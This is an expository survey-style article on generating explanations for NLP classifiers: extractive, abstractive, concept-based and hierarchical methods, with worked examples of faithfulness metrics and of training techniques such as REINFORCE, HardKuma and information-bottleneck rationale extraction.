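# Text explanation generation: extractive rationales, abstractive rationales, concept-based and hierarchy-based methods

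## The four families and what each one shows the reader

Text explanation generation is the area of natural language processing (NLP) that tries to give people a readable account of why a language model produced a particular output. The model might sort film reviews into positive and negative, judge whether some evidence supports a claim, or choose an answer to an exam question. An explanation method adds to that output a few words picked out of the input, a newly written sentence of justification, a list of themes found in the text, or a tree of scored phrases. People use these explanations to look for errors in a model and, according to Jingyi Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), to decide whether and how to rely on its output.

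Rationales began as a way to train better classifiers. In 2007, Zaidan and colleagues trained on film reviews using both the labels and the passages a person had highlighted as support for them. Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) note in *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* that explaining the classifier was not the core aim. In *From outputs to insights*, Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024) credit Lei and colleagues with making explanation the goal in 2016, with a system that finds the supporting words itself and predicts from those words alone. In 2018, Camburu and colleagues published e-SNLI, a set of inference problems with human-written reasons, from which models could learn to write their own.

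### Why a score for every word is not yet an explanation

Consider a classifier that reads the sentence "The acting is flat, but the story never fails to surprise" and labels it positive. The simplest way to find out why is to delete one word, run the classifier again, and record how far its score for "positive" drops. For a word xᵢ in a text x, with label y, this leave-one-out score is

Score(xᵢ) = S_y(x) − S_y(x without xᵢ)

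where S_y is the classifier's score for the label. Eleven words give eleven numbers, and software usually shows them as a heat map, darker where the number is larger.

Suppose a heat map marks "never", "fails" and "surprise" as positive and "flat" as negative. The classifier may have treated "never fails" as a single phrase of praise, or it may have learned from its training data that each of the positive words separately tends to appear in good reviews. Both could produce much the same heat map, so a reader can't easily tell which happened.

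Someone must also choose a rule for turning the scores into an explanation. For attention weights (numbers inside a network that set how much each word counts), Mendez Guzman and colleagues mention two such rules: keeping the k highest-scoring words, or keeping the passage with the highest total score. The two rules can produce different explanations from the same scores. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in their review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, use the term "explanation indeterminacy" for the problem that importance scores do not translate directly into something a person can interpret. Different scoring methods also give different results. In one negative film review that Sun and colleagues reproduce, integrated gradients picks out "bad", "sucks" and "hate", while two other methods do poorly at identifying the telling words.

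### The four kinds of output

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues point to methods that generate the explanation itself. They divide these into rationale-based, concept-based and hierarchy-based methods, and split the rationale-based ones into extractive and abstractive. They define a rationale as a short piece of text that is enough to justify the prediction.

An extractive rationale consists only of words from the input. The typical architecture has two modules. A generator marks each word with a 1 or a 0, and a predictor receives only the words marked 1 and has to produce the label from them; the two train together, with penalties that keep the selection short and unbroken. For the film sentence the output might be "the story never fails to surprise". (Readers who go to the literature should know that Lei and colleagues call the predictor the "encoder", whereas Mendez Guzman and colleagues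 use "encoder" for the module that selects.)

An abstractive rationale is new text generated from the original text, often together with the predicted label. The generator is usually a language model or a sequence-to-sequence network trained on human-written explanations. Here it might write, "The reviewer finds the acting dull, but the praise for a story full of surprises outweighs that." No selection of words from the input could express that the praise outweighs the criticism. Sun and colleagues give a simpler example, "the movie is fantastic". An extractive method only highlights "fantastic", while an abstractive rationale can add that the word is strongly positive and is not negated.

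Concept-based methods show which recurring meanings, called concepts, are present in a text. A concept, such as "service" in restaurant reviews, is shared by passages in many different texts, and the passage that triggers it in a given text is called the excerpt. In EDUCE, a system that Bouchacourt and Denoyer proposed in 2019, the model picks one excerpt per concept, checks whether the excerpt triggers that concept, and records the result as a one or a zero. It then classifies the text using only these ones and zeros. For the film sentence, a reader might see "acting: −", with the excerpt "acting is flat", and "story: +", with the excerpt "never fails to surprise". Producing these signs requires more than detecting concepts, because a one or a zero records only whether the text mentions acting. In a system like EDUCE, the concept would have to be closer to "weak acting" to count against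 the film.

A hierarchical explanation splits the text into phrases and the phrases into words, and gives each piece a contribution score. The input is a text together with the model's output for it, and the typical procedure works down from the whole sentence or up from the single words. Part of such a tree for the film sentence, with illustrative numbers, looks like this:

```
The acting is flat, but the story never fails to surprise   +0.6
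├─ The acting is flat                                       −0.7
└─ but the story never fails to surprise                    +0.8
   ├─ but the story                                         +0.1
   └─ never fails to surprise                               +0.8
      ├─ never fails                                        +0.4
      │  ├─ never                                           −0.1
      │  └─ fails                                           −0.6
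      └─ to surprise                                        +0.3
```

"Fails" is negative, but "never fails" is positive. The scores of the two words add up to −0.7, while the phrase scores +0.4. The gap of 1.1 is the feature interaction, which is the part of a phrase's effect that its individual words do not account for. The tree settles the question the heat map left open because it scores each piece as a separate text, whereas leave-one-out only removes "fails" from a sentence that still contains "never".

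### Convincing, accurate and easy to follow

Suppose the classifier labels any text containing the word "surprise" as positive, because the word appeared mostly in favourable reviews in its training data. A separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote for film reviews, receives the sentence and the label. It writes that the praise for the story outweighs the complaint about the acting. Any reader would accept this explanation, but it is false as an account of the classifier. Removing the clause about acting doesn't change the label, but replacing "surprise" with "impress" may flip it.

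The explanation is plausible but not faithful. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and researchers often approximate it by how well the explanation agrees with the reasons people themselves give. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what determined the model's prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for keeping the two strictly separate. One of their examples of high plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness is a text generator that learned from human explanations. They also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation. Because any explanation simplifies the model and so loses information,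 they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

Comprehensibility, a third property, is how easily a reader can take in an explanation and use it to understand the model. It is unrelated to comprehensiveness, which tests faithfulness by removing the rationale and checking whether the prediction weakens. Mendez Guzman and colleagues list comprehensibility as "understandability" and report that Ehsan and colleagues measured it by asking people to rate, on a five-point scale, how much a rationale helped them see why a model behaved as it did. A high rating doesn't prove that people understand the model, since they can feel that they do when the explanation has misled them.

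An explanation can be useful without reflecting anything the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine heat maps that mark random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the heat maps that mark content words and would make better decisions.

Some researchers doubt that explanations should aim for plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* describes plausibility as an explanation's ability to convince people of a prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct or the explanation is faithful, and treats pursuing it as an ethical problem.

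The concern in that 2020 paper is that a system built to convince no longer has the same goal as the person who relies on it. Jingyi Sun, by contrast, counts plausibility, faithfulness and practical utility as complementary qualities. The ethical objection applies most strongly to abstractive methods, because they learn from text that people wrote. According to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), large language models' written explanations are more plausible than those from other methods but come without guarantees of faithfulness, and changing the prompt can change the explanation.

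### Where the four-way division strains

The four families group methods by what they show the reader, regardless of when the explaining component is built. Sun and colleagues distinguish joint methods, in which the explaining component is part of the model and trains with it, from post hoc methods, which start from a model that is already trained. They classify all explanation generation as joint because most existing work trains the two parts together, though they acknowledge that importance scores from a trained model can also be used to extract a rationale.

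The label looks wrong for hierarchy-based methods. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) presents HEDGE, an algorithm that takes a text and the class the model has already predicted for it. HEDGE repeatedly splits the text until only single words remain, which takes ten splits for the film sentence, and it never changes the model. Sun and colleagues themselves write that the procedure works with any neural architecture, and *PE* (2024), which proposes a faster way to build such trees, also calls HEDGE model-agnostic. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) builds its trees from leave-one-out scores or from LIME, a technique that fits a simple model around a single prediction, and both need only a trained model to query.

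Contextual decomposition, the earliest hierarchical method in the review, splits a network's output into two terms, the contribution of a phrase and everything else. It computes these terms from a network that is already trained, so there is no second module to train. The review's overview could have shown how this differs from methods that do train a second module, since it lists kernel-based methods as both joint and post hoc.

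The families and the time of training combine like this:

| Method | What the reader gets | Joint or post hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' generator and predictor | selected words | joint |
| Top-scoring words from a trained classifier | selected words | post hoc |
| One network that writes both label and reason | written sentences | joint |
| Separate text generator added to a classifier | written sentences | post hoc |
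| EDUCE | concepts with excerpts | joint |
| Contextual decomposition, HEDGE | scored phrases | post hoc |

Training an explanation jointly with the model does not make it faithful. For a time, many researchers took attention weights as explanations because attention is part of the model and trains with it, but later experiments cast doubt on them. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that claims of built-in interpretability have to pass the same tests as post hoc methods. The balance has also shifted toward post hoc methods since 2021. Jingyi Sun describes highlights, her term for selected or scored parts of the input, as typically post hoc.

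A selected phrase, a written reason or a tree explains one prediction about one text. Sun and colleagues see an advantage in concepts here, because a concept gathers passages from many texts under one meaning. The advantage is partial, since "Story: +" still explains only one review. The list of concepts and the weight each one carries towards a label are shared across reviews, but a reader who sees only single explanations will not see those weights applied elsewhere.

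Hierarchies have a different problem, because a tree consists of scored phrases and the original complaint was about scores. Fully split, the film sentence gives 21 scores (one for the whole sentence, nine for the phrases in between and eleven for the words), compared with eleven in the heat map. The tree does show how "never" and "fails" combine, but the reader still has to turn the numbers into a reason. Sun and colleagues nonetheless introduce the whole group as methods that explain in the form of text and are therefore easier to understand and use, and they cite no study of readers to support this.

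Surveys of rationalization, their term for explanation in natural language, use only two families. Gurrapu and colleagues distinguish explanations taken from the input from newly generated ones. Mendez Guzman and colleagues do the same, and also classify methods by whether their two modules train together or one after the other. The two-family scheme is tidier, and the training distinction supplies some of what the 2021 scheme lacks, but concepts no longer have a family of their own. Mendez Guzman and colleagues list a 2020 method by Bashier and colleagues as extractive, although it groups rationales into concepts and the 2021 review cites it for its definition of a concept. Gurrapu and colleagues describe ConRAT, another concept-based system, without giving concepts a family. They also count LIME as extractive, which puts a list of word scores in the same family as a selected phrase.

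More recent schemes often use other criteria. *Explainability in Practice* (Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by how they access the model: intrinsic, post hoc, probing of internal representations, and techniques native to large language models. *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues, 2025) covers explanations elicited by a prompt and also records the task, the audience and the goal, which the older schemes ignore. Jingyi Sun's scheme stays closest to the form of the output. Its classes are highlights, natural language explanations and chain-of-thought reasoning, which is the steps a model writes out before its answer. She places interactions between words or passages under highlights. Chain-of-thought gets its own class partly because researchers introduced it to improve answers rather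 than to explain them. By form alone, it would belong with the abstractive rationales, since the model writes it in its own words.

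## How faithfulness and comprehensibility are measured

Researchers test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the input and measuring the effect on the prediction, because they have no record of the model's real reasons to compare an explanation against. They test comprehensibility by asking people to rate an explanation or use it in a task.

### Deleting the rationale and deleting the rest

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, put together seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, and proposed two measures of faithfulness to go with them. For an input x, a rationale r and the label y that the model predicted for x, these are

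sufficiency = p(y|x) − p(y|r)

comprehensiveness = p(y|x) − p(y|x without r)

where p is the probability the model gives to y. Low sufficiency is good, because the rationale alone then yields nearly the same prediction. High comprehensiveness is good, because the model then loses confidence without the rationale.

In the earlier film sentence, the rationale is "the story never fails to surprise". Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the full sentence, 0.84 for the rationale alone and 0.35 for the remaining text, "The acting is flat, but". Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06 and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, so the rationale does well on both.

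A more sufficient rationale gets a lower sufficiency score, which is awkward. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) follows this convention, but *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) reports sufficiency so that higher is better. Either measure can also be negative. For example, the rationale above leaves out the complaint about the acting, so the classifier could easily be more confident with the rationale than with the whole sentence.

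A rationale can do well on one score and poorly on the other. If a reviewer writes "A wonderful film. I loved every minute", the first sentence is probably enough for a positive label, but deleting it may change nothing because the second sentence is also enough. *Lost in Interpretation* takes this pattern to mean that the evidence is sufficient by itself but the model did not need it.

Scores are only comparable between rationales of similar length, because a rationale that consists of the entire input has a sufficiency of zero. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues keep as many top-scoring words as human rationales in that dataset contain on average. Alternatively, they average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words.

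### The damage that deletion does

The main objection to erasure is that a text with words missing is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. The film classifier was probably never trained on a review that stops at "but", so its 0.35 might mean that the praise mattered, or it might only reflect the broken sentence. Hooker and colleagues made this argument in 2019, and *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) repeats it for sufficiency, which usually requires deleting most of the text.

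Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a stronger argument. For one particular trained model, they say, the cause of the drop is clear, since changing the words changed the prediction. Their own argument is that readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. If a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher "removes" a word by replacing it with a mask token (a placeholder symbol), every importance score depends on the model's output for a lone mask, which it never saw in training. That output comes largely from the starting weights and the random seed rather than from training.

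*ICE* (2026) compares raw comprehensiveness scores with a test of whether an explanation does better than randomly chosen tokens. It covers 120 configurations (ten commercial models, six reasoning tasks and two measures) and uses chain-of-thought steps as the explanations. On comprehensiveness, the two methods disagreed in 44 per cent of cases, and in 92 per cent of those disagreements only the raw score favoured the explanation. The raw scores there were typically between 0.65 and 0.99, but random tokens scored about as high. The 44 per cent depends on the chosen thresholds (0.5 for the raw score and a 55 per cent win rate for the test), so I would not read much into the exact figure.

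The original benchmark already included random deletion as a point of reference, and this comparison is the easiest way to answer the objection. On film reviews, deleting the words that LIME ranked highest gave a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random words. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, attention weights scored 0.037 and random words 0.034, so the attention ranking was hardly better than chance. The comparison isn't perfect, because random deletions leave scattered gaps, while deleting a rationale often leaves one large gap.

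Another reply is to remove words in a less disruptive way. Hase and colleagues deleted the same random words from texts by five methods and checked how well accuracy held up:

- cutting the words out of the text
- replacing them with a mask token
- replacing their numerical representations with zeros
- making the network's attention skip them
- averaging the predictions over a language model's guesses at the missing words

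Mask tokens and skipping worked best for ordinary models. Averaging over guesses was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although it sounds like the most natural option. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) instead uses padding tokens, which bring short texts up to a fixed length, on the grounds that models learn to treat them as uninformative. However, padding normally comes at the end of a text, so a review with padding in the middle is still unusual input.

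The most thorough response is to train the model on incomplete texts too, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. It also made the explanations score worse on comprehensiveness, by up to 24 points when the researchers searched for good rationales by trying random subsets of words. They think an ordinary model's confidence is easier to push to 0 or 1 with texts it has never learned to handle. If so, part of the ordinary models' high scores had little to do with the explanations.

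This seems to me the best of the replies, but it explains a model trained in a special way, so someone who wants to explain a classifier already in use would have to retrain it first. Two alternatives have their own drawbacks. ROAR, Hooker and colleagues' method, retrains the model on texts with the important words removed, but it can only judge large sets of explanations at once. EVAL-X trains a separate model to do the scoring, and that model may not rely on the same words as the one under study.

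Researchers can still optimise the scores directly. In the same experiments, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons by trying many subsets and keeping the best. Brinner and Zarrieß's method optimises both measures, together with a preference for compact passages. Hase and colleagues accept optimisation once the model has been trained on incomplete texts. That makes sense if the two measures define a good rationale, but a high score is then weak evidence that the rationale is good in any other way.

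### Agreement with human highlights

Researchers can also compare the model's rationale with the words a person marked. Suppose a person highlights "never fails to surprise" and the model selects "the story never fails to surprise". Four of the model's six words are in the human highlight (precision 0.67), and the model found all four of the human's words (recall 1.00). Token F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.80. Span overlap is the number of words the two passages share divided by the number of words that appear in at least one of them, here 4/6 or 0.67. DeYoung and colleagues count an overlap above 0.5 as a match.

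These scores measure plausibility. For the earlier classifier that calls any text containing "surprise" positive, the faithful rationale is the single word "surprise", which gets a token F1 of only 0.40. The rationale "never fails to surprise" gets 1.00, although three of its four words made no difference to the classifier. A researcher who selected methods by this score would reject the one that revealed the classifier's fault.

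The difference is visible in real results. In the *ERASER* experiments, attention weights agreed better with human highlights than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all seven. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, for example, attention scored 0.606 for agreement and 0.080 for comprehensiveness, while LIME scored 0.544 and 0.223. (The agreement score here is the area under a precision-recall curve, which rewards a method for ranking the human's words above the others.)

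The human highlights used as a standard vary between annotators. DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement for six datasets and found that Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.618 to 0.854. *LITEX* (2025) had two annotators highlight 201 items from e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The overlap between the two annotators was 0.889, but their overlap with the dataset's original highlights was only 0.659 and 0.712. Both annotators had seen the label and a written explanation, so they already knew which reason to mark. I'd treat 0.889 as close to an upper limit, and the lower figures as a reason not to read much into small differences between methods.

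People can highlight the same words for different reasons. In one example from *LITEX*, two people highlight "sweatshirt" and "tank top" to explain the same label. One means that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Of 1,002 items with at least three human explanations each, 61 per cent had explanations that used more than one type of reasoning.

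### Predicting the model from its explanation

Many early studies scored written reasons with BLEU, which counts the phrases that a generated text shares with a human one. BLEU has the same weakness as agreement with highlights. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that if the correct answer is A and the model says B, BLEU gives a higher score to an explanation that argues for A than to one that argues for B.

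They measure simulatability instead. An observer sees the input and tries to predict the model's output, right or wrong, with and without the explanation:

simulatability gain = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

The subtraction matters because many outputs are easy to guess from the text. But an explanation can still score well by stating the output. If it is "This review is positive", the observer will be right every time without learning why the model gave that output. Hase and colleagues call this label leakage. They don't consider it bad in itself, since human explanations leak the label about 85 per cent of the time on the commonsense questions and about 97 per cent on e-SNLI.

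To adjust for it, they check whether the observer can predict the output from the explanation alone. If so, the explanation counts as leaking. They then compute the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two, however many explanations each group contains:

LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose a classifier explains its predictions for 100 film reviews, and an observer can guess 80 per cent of the predictions from the reviews alone. Ninety explanations just state the label, so the observer's accuracy on those rises from 80 to 100 per cent. The other ten are confusing, and accuracy on those falls from 80 to 60 per cent. Overall accuracy rises from 80 to 96 per cent, an apparent gain of 16 points. The adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight, so it is ½ (20 − 20) = 0.

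The correction is only partial, because the ninety empty explanations still score 20 points within their own group and only the other ten offset those points. If every explanation leaked, there would be no second group to average with. The small group can also make the score noisy, because on a dataset like e-SNLI a few per cent of the explanations may determine half the score.

Still, the adjustment can reverse a ranking. One system that Hase and colleagues tested is a single network that answers a commonsense question and then explains its answer. The observer correctly predicted 92.31 per cent of the answers with the system's explanations and 90.11 per cent with human explanations. After adjustment, the system's explanations scored −1.31 points and the human explanations scored 14.73. The margin of error was about 4 points, so the system's explanations had no detectable benefit beyond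 leakage.

The observer in these experiments was T5, a language model, because human observers are slow and expensive. As a check, three of the researchers took the observer's role for 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with T5's (0.53), but their scores for individual explanations correlated only moderately (0.29). This is a problem for measuring comprehensibility, because a model's success with an explanation doesn't establish that a person would find it easy to follow.

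Human ratings also have problems. When crowd workers rated explanations from 1 to 5, their ratings correlated poorly with the adjusted score. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer. Studies in which readers use an explanation to do a real task are more informative, but they cost more.

### Which measures fit which family

| Family | Deleting words | Agreement with people | Simulatability |
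|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive rationales | yes | with human highlights | yes |
| Abstractive rationales | no | with human-written reasons | yes, adjusted for leakage |
| Concepts | excerpts only | excerpts, or human concept labels | yes |
| Hierarchies | after choosing words or phrases | after choosing words or phrases | yes, but the tree shows the label |

A written explanation isn't part of the input, so it can't be deleted to test its effect on the prediction. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls the erasure measures unsuitable for such explanations, and researchers have developed other tests, such as inserting a word that changes the prediction and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In concept-based methods, deleting an excerpt tests whether that passage affected the prediction, but testing the concept itself requires changing its score and checking whether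 the prediction changes.

An erasure test leaves most of a hierarchy untested. The film tree has 21 scores, and deleting its highest-scoring phrase, "never fails to surprise", tests only one of them. The deletion doesn't show whether "never" reverses the effect of "fails", which was the reason for building a tree.

Simulatability is the only measure in the table that covers all four families without changing what it tests, but I doubt it can rank them. A tree shows the score for the whole sentence at the top, so an observer can read the label from it, and almost every tree would count as leaking. Simulatability scores also depend on how hard the task is, which is why Hase and colleagues warn against comparing them across datasets. An observer may also predict a model's output correctly from an explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it, as with the heat maps that mark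 punctuation whenever the model is wrong.

Even measures within one family can conflict. One alternative to sufficiency is the fraction of words that must be deleted before the prediction flips. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* notes that the explanations that score best on this measure can have the worst sufficiency. Jingyi Sun found that highlights of interacting phrases did best on most properties, but with a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotations. Sun also found that highlighted words with high faithfulness scores did not necessarily show well whether a model had used the context it was given.

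## How extractive rationales are selected and trained

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) describes a classifier with two parts. The first selects the words that form the rationale, and the second makes its prediction from those words alone. A deletion test, by contrast, checks a rationale after a classifier has read the whole text. Most later extractive methods keep the two-part design and change how the selecting part learns.

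### The generator, the mask and the predictor

The generator is a neural network that reads a text x in both directions and gives each word a probability of selection. Because it reads the whole text, the probability for "fails" can depend on the "never" before it. A random draw then turns the probabilities into a mask z, which has a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for every other word. The predictor estimates the label y from the selected words.

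In the simpler version of the model, the draws for different words are independent once the text is given:

p(z|x) = p(z₁|x) · p(z₂|x) · … · p(z_l|x)

where l is the number of words. Independent draws can't coordinate to pick out a phrase, so Lei and colleagues also built a version in which each draw depends on the earlier ones. It did slightly better.

The training data contain texts and labels but no marked rationales, so the generator has to learn from a cost with two parts. One part is the prediction error, which is a squared error here because the task was to predict ratings:

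L = ‖predictor(z, x) − y‖²

The other part is a penalty on the mask itself:

Ω(z) = λ₁·|z| + λ₂·Σ|z_t − z_(t−1)|

Here |z| is the number of selected words, and the sum counts how often the mask switches between 0 and 1 along the text. The researcher sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Two masks for a ten-word text show the effect:

```
0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0    4 words, 2 switches    4λ₁ + 2λ₂
0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0    4 words, 8 switches    4λ₁ + 8λ₂
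```

Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ when they extracted rationales from beer reviews, which makes these costs 8λ₁ and 20λ₁. Four scattered words are then worth selecting only if they lower the prediction error by at least 12λ₁ more than the phrase does. (A phrase at the very start or end of a text switches only once, so it is a little cheaper than the same phrase in the middle.)

Brinner and Zarrieß favour phrases over single words in rationales because a word's effect can depend on its neighbours, as when "good" follows "not". They add that the neighbouring words belong in the rationale even when there is no "not", because a reader needs them to confirm that it is absent.

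### Learning from random draws

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This works for the predictor because its input is fixed once the mask is drawn. The generator is harder to train because the loss on a drawn mask gives no usable slope for the generator's probabilities. If the probability for "surprise" rises from 0.90 to 0.91, the drawn entry will almost always stay the same, and so will the loss. Occasionally the entry flips and the loss jumps.

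The expected cost, averaged over all possible masks, does change smoothly with the probabilities. But a text of l words has 2^l masks, which is 1,024 for ten words and roughly 4 × 10⁴³ for a beer review of average length (145 words). Lei and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient from a few sampled masks:

∇E[cost] = Σ_z cost(z) · ∇p(z|x)
= Σ_z cost(z) · p(z|x) · ∇log p(z|x)
= E[cost(z) · ∇log p(z|x)]

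The second line uses the identity ∇log p = ∇p / p. The third line is an average over masks drawn from the generator, so a program can estimate it by drawing a few masks and averaging the quantity in brackets. The technique is a form of REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

The estimate is correct on average but can be badly wrong on any one draw. For example, if a word has a selection probability of 0.5, and the cost is 0.2 with the word and 0.6 without it, the true gradient is −0.4, so the expected cost falls as the probability rises. A draw that includes the word gives an estimate of 0.2 / 0.5 = +0.4, and a draw that leaves it out gives −0.6 / 0.5 = −1.2. These average to −0.4, but the estimate has the wrong sign in half of the draws. The problem is worse in a real review, where the same cost is used for 145 separate choices.

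In practice, this noise makes results vary between training runs. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, 2020) rebuilt the model with BERT, a pretrained language network, and trained it five times with different random seeds. On short sentences labelled for sentiment, one variant's F1 score ranged from 0.49 to 0.83.

### The beer-review test

Lei and colleagues tested their model on reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, where users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. Other researchers had labelled each sentence in 994 reviews with the aspect it describes. A model that predicts the rating for smell should select words from the sentences about smell, and the table shows the percentage of selected words that come from sentences about the right aspect.

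| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Highest attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Generator and predictor | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

All three methods selected about 13 per cent of the words for appearance and 7 per cent for the other two aspects. This was strong evidence in 2016 that a model could learn to find relevant passages from ratings alone.

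The test behind these percentages was lenient, though, because it counted any word in the right sentence as correct, even "the". The data also needed filtering. Ratings for different aspects of a beer had an average correlation of 63.5 per cent, so a model could predict the rating for appearance from a sentence about smell. For each aspect, the researchers kept the 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which its rating was hardest to predict from the other ratings. They left out taste because its rating was still too strongly correlated with the overall rating.

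Their other experiment tested finding similar questions on the forum AskUbuntu. A model that used 11.6 per cent of a question's words had a mean average precision (a score for how high the similar questions rank) of 54.6, compared with 53.0 for the full body of the question. Removing most of the text helped slightly, probably because the questions contain a lot of irrelevant detail. Using the titles alone scored even higher, at 60.0.

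### Masks that let the gradient through

If random draws block the gradient, one remedy is to move the randomness somewhere harmless. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, have the generator output two positive numbers, a and b, for each word. A program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)
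t = −0.1 + 1.2k
z = min(1, max(0, t))

The first line draws a sample strictly between 0 and 1 from the Kumaraswamy distribution. The second stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1. The third sets every value below 0 to 0 and every value above 1 to 1. The "Hard" in the method's name, HardKuma, refers to this last step.

With a and b both at 0.5, draws of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for u give mask values of 0, 0.575 and 1. About 16 per cent of all draws give exactly 0 and 21 per cent give exactly 1. Because u doesn't depend on the network, and the mask value is a continuous function of a and b for any given u, the ordinary gradient can reach the generator without REINFORCE.

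HardKuma also gives better control over length. The probability that a word's value is exactly 0 can be calculated with a formula, and so can the expected number of selected words. Bastings and colleagues set a target share of the text and let training adjust the penalty weight until the model met it, whereas Lei and colleagues had to try different weights by hand. On the beer reviews, 98.1, 96.8 and 89.8 per cent of the words HardKuma selected were in the right sentences, at the same lengths as before. The gain is largest for palate, at more than nine points.

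On a five-class sentiment task, HardKuma matched the full-text model on the validation data while using about 40 per cent of the words. On the test data, its accuracy was 45.84 per cent, below the full-text model's 47.4 per cent but above REINFORCE's 42.22 per cent.

The drawback is that some words get fractional weights, such as 0.575. When HardKuma makes a prediction, it checks whether each word's weight is most likely to be 0, 1 or in between, and uses an average if it is in between. A plain highlight shows words with weights of 0.2 and 1 in the same way, although the predictor receives them at very different strengths.

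A more common technique is the Gumbel-softmax. It adds random noise to the generator's scores for keeping and dropping a word, takes the difference d between the two noisy scores, and computes

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/τ))

where τ is a setting called the temperature. If d is 0.5, then s is 0.52 at a temperature of 5 and 0.99 at a temperature of 0.1. High temperatures give steady gradients but vague masks, and low temperatures give the reverse, so training often starts high and ends low. A variant called straight-through rounds s to 0 or 1 before the predictor receives it, and computes the gradient as if there had been no rounding. This gradient is only approximate, but the predictor always works with a real selection. The stretch and cut from HardKuma can also be applied to these values, which gives what *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) calls the Hard Concrete distribution.

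### Setting the length with an information bottleneck

The penalty λ₁·|z| always rewards dropping one more word. Sun and colleagues observe that the dropped words usually contain something useful, even if it isn't essential, so accuracy falls as the rationale gets shorter. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, try to manage this trade-off with an idea from information theory. A good rationale R should tell the predictor as little as possible about the input X and as much as possible about the label Y, which means minimising

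I(X, R) − β·I(R, Y)

where I is mutual information (how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other) and β sets the balance. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for real texts, so Paranjape and colleagues derive a substitute:

E[−log q(y|R)] + β·Σ KL(θ_j ‖ π)

The first term is the usual prediction loss, and β now weights the compression term. Their model selects whole sentences, and θ_j is its probability of selecting sentence j. The prior π is a fixed number that says what share of sentences a rationale should contain. The KL divergence measures how far θ_j has moved from π:

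KL(θ ‖ π) = θ·log(θ/π) + (1 − θ)·log((1 − θ)/(1 − π))

Suppose people mark about a fifth of the sentences as evidence, so π is 0.2. A sentence with a selection probability of 0.2 has no penalty. Raising the probability to 0.9 gives a penalty of 1.15, and lowering it to 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.18. This penalty pulls every sentence's probability towards 0.2, rather than towards 0 as the older penalty does. The probability moves away from 0.2 only if that improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

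Despite its name, the information bottleneck objective used by Paranjape and colleagues limits how many sentences are selected, regardless of how much information each contains. The full derivation includes another term for the information in the selected sentences, but they treat it as a constant, which requires the selection probability to be unrelated to how predictable the text is.

The method controls length well. With a target of 20 per cent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, it selected 22 per cent of the sentences on average. A length penalty that switches off once the rationale is short enough selected only 4 per cent. With a target of 25 per cent on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the method selected 26 per cent and the length penalty 11 per cent.

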